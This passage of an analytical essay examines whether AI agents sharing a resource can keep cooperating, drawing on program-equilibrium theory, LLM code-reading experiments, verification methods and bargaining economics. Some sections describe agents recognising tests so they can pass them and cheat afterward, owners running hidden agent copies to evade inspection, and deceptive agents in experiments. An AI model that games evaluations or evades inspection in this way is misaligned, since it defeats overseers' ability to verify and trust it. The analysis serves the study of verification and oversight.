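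Partial information can also turn out to be worthless. An undetectable deviation is a change in what an agent does that leaves everything the others can observe about it unchanged. In the formal version, a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief it might receive and any action it might want to take, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which nobody randomizes produce exactly the same outcomes as in the original game. The proof is short:

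1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but player A's action isn't its best response to what player B does.
2. A can replace its program with one that looks the same to B and takes the better action.
3. B's program receives the same belief as before, so B's action doesn't change.
4. A is now better off, so the two programs weren't in equilibrium after all.

Each player's action must therefore be a best response to the other's, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, players can always reach such an equilibrium by submitting programs that ignore their input.

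The theorem covers two players, but the same steps work for ten. If every agent can swap in a lookalike that takes a different amount, full restraint is not stable, because any one agent could take 33 units while the other nine take 6 each. The only stable outcome is the original trap, in which each agent takes about 10.9 units. A single agent with one profitable lookalike is enough to break a particular agreement.

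How much an agent knows about another agent matters less than what it knows. It could know the other agent's developer, model family and safety record and still have no reason to trust it, if a cheat could share all three. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the principle from contract theory that an extra signal can improve a contract only if it provides new information about what the other party did.

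They also measured how much transparency cooperation needs, using the eight programs from their earlier simulations of the prisoner's dilemma. Their scale runs from 0, where a signal reveals nothing about which program the opponent is, to 1, where it identifies the program exactly. Some signals were based on how similarly two programs behave, and others on how similar their code is.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and signals about behavior, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 there was also a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals about behavior and 0.07 for signals about code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Below the thresholds, populations ended up defecting, except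 in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling.

These thresholds assume one answer to the open question about proof length mentioned earlier. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. A bigger problem is that players could choose from only eight programs, so nobody could write a new one to resemble a cooperator. Real developers can write such programs, so a threshold of 0.14 is probably too optimistic when they want to deceive.

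### How well language models read strategies

Until recently, few programs could make much sense of an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analyzing the code worked so badly that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognizing famous strategies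 by their labels.

Newer models would probably do better, but a model that scores 88% wouldn't necessarily catch 88% of cheats, because the score counts both kinds of mistake and nobody wrote these strategies to fool a reader. Errors on honest code also add up in a group. If a model misread each honest agent 12% of the time, a group of ten honest agents would set off at least one false alarm about 72% of the time.

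Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi-K2 play each other in matches of ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a Python program that could read the opponent's program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. The agents could study the opponent's previous program before writing their next one. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

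They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. Taking a coin of the other player's color earns a point but costs that player two. The researchers ran each pairing ten times and compared average payoffs:

- All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost some payoff to the other two types. The researchers call this exploitation moderate.
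- The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, although they made the most attempts to exploit them and were the only ones to use feints often.
- When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, payoff maximizers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type.

It's less clear that transparency produced the cooperation. The programs examined their opponent's code mostly in the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved to simple variants of tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation even if nobody sees any code.

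Glass's experiment removes repeated play. One player, the dictator, either splits an endowment equally with a recipient or takes all of it. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English, such as "I always TAKE" or a promise to treat others as they would treat the dictator. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents in each encounter and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played as dictator against all nine, including a copy of itself.

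The dictator shared in 55 of the 81 decisions, or 68%. Among the 36 pairs of different strategies, both sides shared in 19, both took in 8, and one exploited the other in 9. The strategy that always takes exploited only the one that always shares, and finished last. The winning strategy treats others as they would treat it. Of two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 97.5% of the decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 96.3%.

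When the winning strategy meets a copy of itself, the rule "share if the other would share" allows either outcome: both share or both take. DUPOC needed Löb's theorem to resolve this ambiguity. Claude shared because it reasoned that a reciprocal strategy is cooperative in spirit. This reasoning is far more flexible than a proof, but it works only if whoever interprets the documents leans toward cooperation.

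Two of the conditional strategies still ended up taking from each other, although both share with ordinary cooperators. One punishes anyone who is generous to exploiters, including the strategy that always shares. The other punishes anyone who would take from that unconditional sharer, which includes the first strategy. Better verification wouldn't help, because each already identifies the other's policy correctly and they conflict only over what to punish.

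Honesty is also easier to sustain in Glass's game than in the commons example. He measures payoffs on a logarithmic scale, on which the dictator gains about 0.68 by taking instead of sharing and loses 3.43 if the other player does not share. Honesty would therefore be the better choice even if others caught a cheat only 20% of the time, compared with 75% for the ten agents. Agents in this experiment also cannot lie about their strategies, because Claude carries out whatever is in the document, whereas real agents can publish one strategy and follow another.

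### Why neural networks are harder to check

The agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment are neural networks, but they submit ordinary code that others can read. Agents sharing a server could likewise use a short program to set how much they take. This works if the rule is as simple as "take 6 units". If the rule needs judgment, for example about which tasks are urgent, the program may have to call the neural network, and others then have to understand the network too. Glass notes that a practical program today would send its opponent's code to an AI system and act on the answer, which makes the program itself almost irrelevant.

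Proofs about the network itself may be infeasible, as Cooper and colleagues warned. Knowing all its learned weights isn't enough to predict how it will act in a new situation, and Glass considers formal verification hopeless in practice for general programs written by an adversary.

Tests are easier, but they cover only the inputs that someone tries. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can deviate undetectably everywhere else if others see only how it behaves in tests. Random tests can still work if the agent can't tell them from real use. An agent that cheats in one round out of a hundred has about a 75% chance of being caught at least once in 138 such tests. But if it can recognize a test, it can pass any number of them and cheat afterward. Glass raises the same concern about AI systems that may be optimizing for how they look under evaluation.

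Even a perfect inspection covers only the program the inspector saw. A company could show other parties one model and run a different one, or update it the next day. An agent's instructions, tools and stored memories also affect what it does, and checking the weights alone would miss them.

Finally, an agent can keep its promise while its owner uses another agent to get around it. Suppose one of the ten agents takes 6 units, as its inspected code requires, while its owner runs a hidden copy that takes another 27. The owner then gets 1,089, the same as if the original agent had cheated. The owner could also pay an outside agent to take the 27 units. Inspecting the original agent would not reveal either arrangement.

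### Checking something other than the agent's mind

Several technical methods avoid having to predict a neural network's behavior. Each establishes something narrower.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | A particular program is running on a particular machine | What the program will do, and what runs on other machines |
| Cryptographic proof of computation | A particular program produced this output from this input | Whether the program is cooperative, and whether the agent also acts by other means |
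| Agent identifier | Which person or company answers for an agent | What the agent will do, and whether the owner controls other agents under other names |
| Escrow | The money for a fine is available | Whether anyone cheated |
| Monitoring the resource | How much someone took | Who took it, if users can hide their identity |

An attested chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs that fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built in. Others can compare it with the fingerprint of the program they inspected, which makes it much harder to swap in a different program. They still have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip.

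An agent can attach a short cryptographic proof of computation to its output. Others can check the proof without repeating the computation or trusting a chip. Some versions keep the program secret, which would help companies that don't want to show competitors their models. These proofs show where a given output came from, whereas DUPOC looks for a proof of what its opponent will do.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, wants to make both methods usable by AI agents. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes secure hardware as practical today but with weaker guarantees, and the cryptographic tools as not yet practical for many applications. It suggests using secure hardware when little is at stake, and cryptography for higher stakes where the computation is light or users can tolerate a large overhead. It also argues that research on secure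 coordination can progress even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned".

The agency's reasoning on that last point fits the commons example well. One commitment it has in mind is for an agent to verifiably limit the actions available to it. Suppose all of an agent's requests to a server pass through a short filter program that blocks any request above 6 units. Attested hardware can show that the filter is running, and anyone can read its code. Nobody then has to know the goals of the neural network behind it. But the owner could still use a hidden copy of the agent to reach the server by another route, so the server also has to reject requests that don't come through an approved filter.

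Most of this is still a plan. ARIA has nearly £50 million for the work, which covers open-source tools, basic research and a testing ground called the Arena. ARIA says the Arena will be a physical space where AI agents run small organizations that trade, make payments and operate machines. Teams will compete there for prizes, and ARIA expects to open it in early 2027. For now, there is little evidence about how well these methods work when capable agents try to get around them.

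Identifiers address hidden copies more directly, but only if extra ones are hard to get. Suppose an owner registers a second agent under a false name, and the group divides the 60 units equally among eleven apparent members. Each gets about 5.5 units, worth 327 instead of 360. The owner collects about 655 for its two agents, while the other nine members each lose 33. Nothing in the agents' behavior looks wrong, because they all keep to their quotas.

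Escrow ensures that an agent caught cheating pays its fine, but the fine must still be larger when detection is less likely. If the chance of detection is 10%, each of the ten agents must lock up 7,290. Their deposits total 72,900, about thirty times what the agreement earns the group in a round.

Monitoring the resource removes much of the need to verify what agents will do. If a server logs every request, an agent can't exceed its quota undetected, whatever its code. The theorem about undetectable deviations then doesn't apply to overuse.

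Even a record of total use alone helps. If it shows 87 units instead of 60, the agents know that someone cheated, though not who. They can respond with a grim trigger, abandoning the agreement permanently from the next round on. The cheater gains 729 once and loses 241 in every later round, so any agent that expects more than three further rounds does better by keeping the agreement. This works poorly if total use fluctuates for other reasons, because the agents couldn't distinguish one agent's seventh unit from normal variation. But cheating on that scale does little harm. If all ten agents take a seventh unit, each gets 350 instead of 360.

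The case for restraint among AI agents is therefore much stronger for resources with controlled, metered access, such as a server, than for those without it. Access to a person's attention isn't controlled or metered this way, so agents competing for it would have to verify one another's behavior. Even where there is a meter, it records only what agents take. If an agreement gives more units to agents with urgent work, the others still have to decide whether to believe an agent that claims its work is urgent.

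## Whether deals survive many parties with private information

Even if agents can verify what each one takes and bind themselves to the deals they sign, a good deal can fail. Some agents may do better by refusing to sign, or nobody may know what the deal is worth to the others. Both problems tend to get worse as the group grows.

### Why an agent might stay out

Suppose nine of the ten agents agree to choose their total use jointly, and the tenth stays out. The nine now act like a single agent, so the game has two players. As in the two-agent version, each player takes 40 units and each unit is worth 40. The outsider gets 1,600, while the nine members split 1,600 and get about 178 each.

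If two agents stay out, there are three players, and each takes 120/4 = 30 units. Each outsider gets 900, while the eight members share 900 and get 112.5 each, less than the 119 each would get with no agreement. In general, with *k* outsiders, each outsider gets 14,400/(*k* + 2)², and the members split the same amount.

| Agents outside | Each outsider gets | Each member gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 360 |
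| 1 | 1,600 | about 178 |
| 2 | 900 | 112.5 |
| 3 | 576 | about 82 |
| 5 | about 294 | about 59 |
| 8 | 144 | 72 |

The members do badly because outsiders use much of what the members save. With one outsider, each member takes about 4.4 units while the outsider takes 40.

A member can always gain by leaving. The first to leave goes from 360 to 1,600, the second from 178 to 900, and the third from 112.5 to 576. This continues until the last two members, with 72 each, end the deal and everyone gets 119 again.

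### An agreement that binds all or none

The agents can prevent this by adding a clause that the agreement binds nobody unless all ten sign. If nine have signed, the tenth then gets 360 by signing and 119 by refusing, so it signs too.

But suppose the tenth agent refuses anyway. The clause then requires the other nine to abandon the agreement and accept 119 each, although they could get 178 each by going ahead without the tenth, so they would rather not carry out the threat. If the tenth agent expects this, it will refuse and collect 1,600. The clause therefore works only if the nine have bound themselves to carry it out, for example with programs they can't change after seeing who has signed.

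If they can't bind themselves this way, the most likely stable agreement has nine members. None of the nine wants to leave, because the remaining eight would get only 112.5 each by continuing and so would abandon the agreement. Total value is 3,200, close to the maximum of 3,600, but the one agent outside the agreement gets half of it.

Each agent would like to be the one that stays out of the agreement, and they have no obvious way to choose which one it will be. Suppose each decides independently and signs with probability *p*. If all nine others sign, an agent loses 1,240 by signing too. If exactly eight others sign, the agreement needs its signature, and the agent gains about 58.8 by signing. Signing and refusing are equally good when 1,240*p* = 9 × 58.8 × (1 − *p*), so *p* is about 30%. The chance that at least nine agents sign is then about 1 in 7,000.

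A second round of bargaining could recover the missing 400. The nine members could pay the outsider to cut back, and if the two sides split the gain evenly, the outsider would get 1,800 and each member 200. Total use would be the efficient 60, but staying out would pay even better than before. *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (2022) reports a more optimistic result for repeated talks. It finds an efficient equilibrium in which everyone joins at once, provided that agents can renegotiate and talks rarely break off.

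### When one agent cannot commit

Some agents may be unable to bind themselves, perhaps because their owners can change their code at any time. If the clause requires ten binding signatures, one such agent keeps everyone at 119.

The other nine could instead bind themselves first and let the tenth respond. If they take *Y* units in total, the tenth takes half of the remaining 120 − *Y*, so each unit is worth (120 − *Y*)/2. The nine do best with *Y* = 60. Each unit is then worth 30, so each of the nine gets 200 and the tenth gets 900. The nine get much less than they would if the tenth could also commit, but they still do better than with no agreement.

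They could also pay the tenth agent after each round in which it takes only 6 units. It could get 1,089 by taking 33 instead of 360 by taking 6, so the payment has to be at least 729, or 81 from each of the other nine, which leaves them with 279 each. This requires a meter and a binding promise from the nine to pay, but no promise from the tenth.

In both arrangements, the agent that can't commit earns far more than it would by signing. Owners therefore have a reason to make their agents look unable to commit, for example by refusing to install the hardware that would let others check the agents. A server could remove this advantage by rejecting requests from agents that haven't committed.

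### What voluntary participation does to Coase's argument

The Coase theorem assumes that agreements are voluntary. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000), the economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson argue that this should include the choice of whether to take part. In their model of a public good, people first decide separately whether to join, and then only those who joined bargain. Outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient equilibrium.

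A version of the enforcement problem from the section on institutions shows how this can happen. Suppose that stopping a cheat costs 20 and saves each of the other nine agents 6. Any four of them together save 24, which is enough to justify the cost. If exactly four come to the talks, each pays 5 and comes out 1 ahead, while the other five benefit for free.

Suppose that attending the talks costs each agent 1.50. A group of four no longer gains enough to cover that cost. A fifth agent would lower everyone's share of the enforcement cost to 4, but the other four would pay for enforcement without it, so it stays away. Each agent does better by staying away whatever the others do, so nobody attends. The group misses a gain of 34 because of an attendance cost that would have totaled 6 for four agents.

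Larger groups make the problem worse. Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, cite simulations by Dixit and Olson in which each person became less likely to take part as the group grew, a result that later experiments supported. Wakayama and Yamato find the same pattern when the amount of the public good can vary. They also find that people in larger groups are more likely to join a scheme of simple voluntary contributions than one that is efficient for its members. With enough people and a valuable enough public good, the simple scheme can leave everyone better off than the efficient one. A large group of agents may therefore do better with a less ambitious agreement.

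Ellingsen and Paltseva's *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (2011) gives an example in which people can be excluded from a good. It answers an objection that defenders of Coase could raise against Dixit and Olson, that nobody can be excluded from their public good, so property rights aren't well defined and the theorem doesn't apply. In the example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. Each values a good cable at 24 and a basic one at 20, and the cables cost 32 and 25. If the families bought the good cable together and split the cost equally, each would be 8 ahead.

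Suppose family A refuses to contribute, and family B buys a cable alone and later sells A access for half of what it is worth to A. B ends up with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the basic one, so it buys the basic one. A gets 10, more than it would have gotten by cooperating, but the good cable would have given the two families a larger combined gain.

This example assumes that a family that refuses to take part can't make its own offer first, which Ellingsen and Paltseva acknowledge is debatable. Their later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem* (2016), uses a different model of negotiation and reaches a narrower conclusion. In the equilibria it considers, two players always reach an efficient outcome. When there are more than two players and participation is voluntary, none of those equilibria is efficient in some situations.

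Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) found that most substantial real-world examples of Coasean bargaining had more than two parties, though it was unclear whether the results were optimal. Economics textbooks are still divided on the Coase theorem, and six of those they reviewed treat it as a curiosity with little practical value.

### Two agents that keep their values private

So far we have assumed that every agent knows what the others stand to gain. Economists made this a condition of Coase's theorem only after Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that private information can make some losses unavoidable, as Ellingsen and Paltseva recount.

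Suppose agent A has the right to a unit of server time and agent B wants to buy it. Each knows only what the unit is worth to itself, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They should trade whenever B's value is higher than A's. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they will if both agents are free to walk away and nobody else puts in money.

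In one simple procedure, both agents name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if B's price is at least as high as A's. If both bid honestly, every worthwhile trade would happen. But neither wants to, because B can lower the price by bidding less than the unit is worth to it, and A can raise the price by asking for more.

In the standard equilibrium, B bids two-thirds of its value plus 1/12, and A asks for two-thirds of its value plus 1/4. B's rule follows from weighing two effects of a slightly higher bid:

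1. Given A's rule, A's price is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12.
2. If B's value is *v* and it raises its bid *b* slightly, it may win a trade that it would have just missed. That trade is worth *v* − *b* to B.
3. The higher bid also raises the price, by half the increase, in every case where they would have traded anyway. The range of those cases has length *b* − 1/4.
4. The two effects balance when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, which gives *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12.

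The same reasoning gives A's rule. Under these rules, the agents trade only if B's value exceeds A's by at least 1/4. If the unit is worth 0.5 to A and 0.7 to B, A asks for about 0.58 and B bids 0.55, so they miss a gain of 0.2.

If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6. In this equilibrium it is 9/64, about 84% as much. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case, however many rounds of offers it allows. Faster and cheaper negotiation therefore can't recover the other 16%. That loss may be tolerable for two agents, but it can be far greater in a large group.

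### Why private information hurts large groups more

George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite studied bargaining with many parties in 1990. Suppose a proposed deal requires every agent to hold back, and any agent can veto it. Each agent would lose an amount known only to itself, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the group would gain 0.6 per agent, to divide as it likes. The average loss is 0.5, so in a large group the deal is almost certainly worth making.

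If the group offers each agent 0.6, an agent accepts only if its cost is no higher than that.

| Agents | Chance that the deal is worth making | Chance that all accept 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 36% |
| 5 | about 78% | about 8% |
| 10 | about 86% | about 0.6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | almost zero |

It might seem better to ask each agent for its cost and pay more to those that need it. This can help in a small group, but it stops working when there are many agents:

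1. Each agent reports a cost. The group then decides whether to go ahead and what to pay each agent.
2. With thousands of agents, a single report almost never changes the decision.
3. An agent can therefore safely report whatever figure brings the largest payment. To get honest answers, the group has to pay nearly the same amount for every report.
4. Any agent can refuse, so the payment has to satisfy even an agent whose cost is close to 1.
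5. The group therefore needs nearly 1 per agent but has only 0.6, and the deal fails.

In a small group, an agent that exaggerates may lose a deal it wants. That risk disappears as the group grows. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that, in cases like this one, the chance that the deal goes ahead also falls toward zero with group size under any procedure that gives every agent a veto and uses no outside money.

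### Testing Krier's bargaining club

Krier's bargaining club, in which homeowners privately state the least they would accept from a developer, faces this problem. Suppose the club has 100 members whose true minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer will pay up to 60 in total. The total harm from the building is about 50, less than the developer would pay, so it should go ahead.

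If every member must agree and all get the same price, that price must match the highest figure any member reports. Even if all 100 members are honest, the highest figure averages about 0.99, so the club asks for about 99 in total and the developer leaves. The member with the highest figure can also raise the price by inflating it, so the club doesn't always reward honesty as Krier intended.

The club could instead pay each member the figure they report, but then everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Or it could go ahead whenever the figures add up to 60 or less, and pay everyone 0.6. Someone who suffers 0.9 in harm would then lose 0.3 and wouldn't join voluntarily.

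Krier's safeguards help mainly by making the club less voluntary. His charge on high claims discourages exaggeration, but it also falls on people who really would suffer a lot. A group that vetoes a project would have to compensate the losers, so it would have to pay to refuse. Agents might assemble a coalition of 10,000 residents instantly, but the coalition would still have to find out what each resident would accept.

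### Ways around unanimous consent

If the 100 agents vote by majority rule on a deal that pays each of them 0.6, those with costs below 0.6 vote yes, and the deal passes about 97% of the time. The agents with higher costs lose up to 0.4 each. A majority can also approve a deal that leaves the group as a whole worse off. If 60 agents have a cost of 0.5 and 40 have a cost of 0.9, the deal passes 60 to 40, even though the average cost of 0.66 is more than the payment.

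If the starting rights already require restraint, the group gets the 0.6 without a deal. In the two-agent example with full information, starting rights affected only who got what. With private information, they can also determine whether bargaining succeeds, which Segal and Whinston (2013) examine in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*.

A government or a server's owner could raise the missing 0.4 per agent through taxes and pay everyone 1. But if the taxes fall on the agents themselves, some will lose overall.

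A fee works better if agents can decide separately whether to hold back. Suppose each agent that holds back adds 0.6 to the group's total, which is shared equally. The group charges 0.6 to every agent that doesn't hold back and divides the proceeds equally among all agents. The roughly 60% of agents with costs below 0.6 hold back, and the rest pay. Each agent receives 0.36 from the others' restraint and 0.24 from the fees, for a total of 0.6. Those that pay the fee break even, and those that hold back gain. The average gain across all agents is 0.18, compared with 0.1 if everyone had to hold back.

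No agent has to reveal its cost, and none is worse off than with no deal, so all could accept the scheme even if each had a veto. But an agent with a high cost would still do better by staying out, since it gets 0 as a member and would get 0.36 as an outsider. The group therefore still needs an all-or-none clause or some way to make membership compulsory. The fee also can't help with decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as whether to replace a shared server.

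If agents could prove their costs, the group could pay each one slightly more than its cost and have money left over. AI might help most here. An agent could let a trusted inspector read its task list and deadlines, or use the cryptographic methods Krier mentions to support a claim without revealing the underlying data. But these methods can show only that a figure follows from certain data, which an owner could have falsified. Deadlines in a signed contract are easier to check than how much someone dislikes a building.

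### Simulating many opponents

Agents that can read each other's programs avoid some of these problems because each can make its restraint depend on what all the others will do. The simulation-based program described earlier, which occasionally holds back unconditionally and otherwise runs its opponent's program, works for two players.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of those has to simulate two more, and so on. Cooper and colleagues show that if programs hold back without simulating anyone only 1% of the time, the simulations have about a 1% chance of ever finishing. With ten agents and the same 1% rate, there are about 9 simulations at the first level, 79 at the second and 707 at the third. For the simulations to finish reliably, each program would have to hold back without simulating anyone at least eight times in nine, which would make it very easy to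 exploit.

A program could run the program of just one opponent, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this can work in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where defecting punishes everyone. It can fail when the program has to punish a particular cheater, because if it runs player B's program and B defects, it can't determine whether B cheated or was punishing player C.

Their solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers:

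1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below a small threshold, such as 0.01. Because they share the sequence, they all get the same count.
2. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on versions of the sequence with some of the first numbers removed. These simulated programs get lower counts, so the process always reaches zero.
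4. The program treats the results as the history of a repeated game and chooses its action accordingly. It might hold back only if everyone has done so at every earlier step.

A program gets no signal that it is being simulated, so it can't behave well in simulations and cheat in the real game. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores its results has to run each distinct one only once. With ten agents and a threshold of 0.01, it runs about 1,000 different simulations on average. This is easy for short programs but could take a lot of computation if each simulation calls a large AI model.

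Cooper and colleagues show that a folk theorem holds for any number of players if they share random numbers. Any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it, can be sustained in equilibrium. Full restraint by the ten agents is one such outcome.

Without shared random numbers, a cheat can exploit the fact that the programs randomize separately. Suppose one of the ten agents cheats 10% of the time, and the others each respond to cheating by taking about 10.9 units instead of 6. The other programs' simulations show it cheating about 10% of the time, but usually not on the occasions when it really does, so most of the punishment comes when the cheat is taking only 6 units and has little to lose. By taking about 31 units when it cheats, it gets about 395 on average, compared with 360 for honesty.

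A harsher punishment could prevent this. To deter even rare cheating, each of the other nine agents would have to respond by taking at least 19.5 units. If they all did so at once, the value of a unit would fall far below zero.

Sometimes no punishment is enough to deter cheating. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who cheats can get 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. If one pirate cheats three-quarters of the time and the others detect this independently, both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, so the cheat averages 10.75. The cheat isn't deterred if the others cheat in response, either. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs can keep all three pirates cooperating, although the original folk theorem allows that outcome.

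A folk theorem does hold without shared randomness for games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The commons example isn't such a game, because the harm from an extra unit depends on how many units the other agents hold. Agents that share a server could get the shared randomness they need by having it publish random numbers for all of them to use.

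### Hundreds of language-model agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested how large groups behave without bargaining, commitment or institutions. Their motivating example is a service with limited capacity that many AI assistants use at once. The assistants are anonymous, can't negotiate, and slow the service for everyone if too many use it heavily.

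The researchers used three small commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies in plain English and then turned them into code. Half the prompts asked for a "collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a "selfish" one. This produced 9,216 strategies. Because the models didn't have to decide what to do in every round, the researchers could run games with up to 256 players.

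The strategies played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. In the public goods game, contributions are doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common-pool game, each player takes either half or all of its share of a stock that grows back. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

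Large groups did well with only some models, even when every player's strategy came from a prompt to serve the group. In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of these collective players and selfish ones. In groups of 64, even a fully collective group reached only about 50% on a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best. With Claude and GPT, fully collective groups did well at every size, but mostly selfish groups did worse as they grew.

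The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and either a collective or a selfish prompt. Users tended to copy others who earned more. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
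| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues think small groups do better because some of them happen to contain only collective players. Those groups earn much more than the others, so people copy their members. A group of 64 is very unlikely to be all collective, so selfish players nearly always have someone to exploit.

Incentives also change with group size. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The results therefore don't show that group size alone makes language models less cooperative.

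Changing how many games each user played per generation made little difference. Changing how strongly users favored higher earners affected the numbers, but larger groups still carried a greater risk of poor outcomes. The simulation leaves out the cost of switching models and assumes users choose models only by their earnings. The researchers present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast.

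The experiment also gave the agents no way to negotiate, bind themselves or exclude anyone, so it can't show whether those measures would work with 64 agents. In the common-pool game, selection left groups of four with most of the possible gains even without any agreement, but groups of 64 lost nearly all of them, so the measures would have to recover much more in the larger groups.

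## Whether agreement can keep pace with fast depletion

Agents that can verify one another and agree on terms may still do so too late to prevent depletion. Whether they act in time depends on how fast agents take from the resource, how fast the others detect overuse, and how fast they respond. AI could speed up all three. If it speeds them up equally, little changes, but if agents take faster while the others still have to wait for a person before responding, the damage grows.

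### How late a response can come

Suppose the ten agents in the running example hold back until they detect cheating, then abandon the agreement for good. An agent that cheats takes 33 units and gets 1,089 a round until the others respond, and about 119 a round after that. If no one cheats, each agent gets 360 a round.

Whether an agent gains by cheating depends on how much it values payoffs in later rounds, which economists measure with a discount factor, *δ*. If *δ* is 0.99, the agent values a payoff in the next round at 99% of the same payoff now, perhaps because its owner has a 1% chance of shutting it down each round.

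If the others respond after *L* rounds of cheating, the rounds before the response carry a share 1 − *δ*ᴸ of the total weight, and the later rounds carry *δ*ᴸ. The cheat's weighted average payoff is therefore:

1,089(1 − *δ*ᴸ) + 119*δ*ᴸ = 1,089 − 970*δ*ᴸ

Cheating brings no gain if this is at most 360, which requires *δ*ᴸ to be at least 729/970, or about 0.75. This is the same threshold that the chance of detection had to reach, because delay and uncertainty reduce the weight of a punishment in the same way.

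| Discount factor | Rounds the agent expects to play | Longest lag that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 rounds |
| 0.99 | 100 | 28 rounds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 285 rounds |

The longest safe lag is a little under 30% of the time the agent expects to keep using the resource. An agent that expects to need a server for ten hours has no reason to cheat if the others respond within about 2 hours and 50 minutes, whether a round lasts a minute or a second. But if an agent has only 100 one-second rounds of work to do, the others must respond within 28 seconds. Software could respond that quickly, but a person reviewing the case probably couldn't.

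### When the stock can collapse

These figures assume that cheating leaves the resource as productive as before. Cheating does more lasting harm when it depletes the resource, as it can in some fishing simulations with language-model agents.

Suppose a group of agents initially uses 1 unit a minute from a reserve of 1,000 units, and its use doubles every ten minutes because the agents keep starting copies of themselves. If a response takes an hour, use will have grown 64-fold by then, and the group will have consumed about 909 units, compared with 60 at a constant rate.

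A larger reserve barely helps, since doubling its size makes it last 71 minutes instead of 61. Cutting the response time to 30 minutes helps much more, because the group then consumes only about 101 units before it stops.

Collapse also weakens the threat that held the agreement together. At a discount factor of 0.99, an income of 360 a round is worth 36,000 today. If one agent can strip the resource and keep more than 36,000 before anyone responds, it gains by doing so, even though the resource is worth 360,000 to the group. The others can't punish that agent by overusing a resource that no longer exists, so they need something else to take from it, such as a deposit.

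Agents can avoid the delay of deciding what to do by agreeing on the response in advance. Otherwise, even quick bargaining may be too slow. The gradual exchange of promises proposed by Geffner and colleagues took 450 rounds in the two-agent example. If use doubles every ten minutes, those rounds would take less than one doubling at one second each (seven and a half minutes in total), but 45 doublings at one minute each (seven and a half hours).

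The group can also slow depletion by limiting how fast total use grows. If a server lets total use double no more than once an hour, the group consumes about 87 units in the first hour instead of 909. The limit works before anyone has determined whether the growth is legitimate, but it also delays users with urgent work.

### Quick reactions in the laboratory

When people can see exactly what others do, quick reactions make cooperation much easier. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds before switching partners. A player earned 10 points for a full minute of mutual cooperation and nothing while cooperating with a defector. The researchers varied the other two payoffs.

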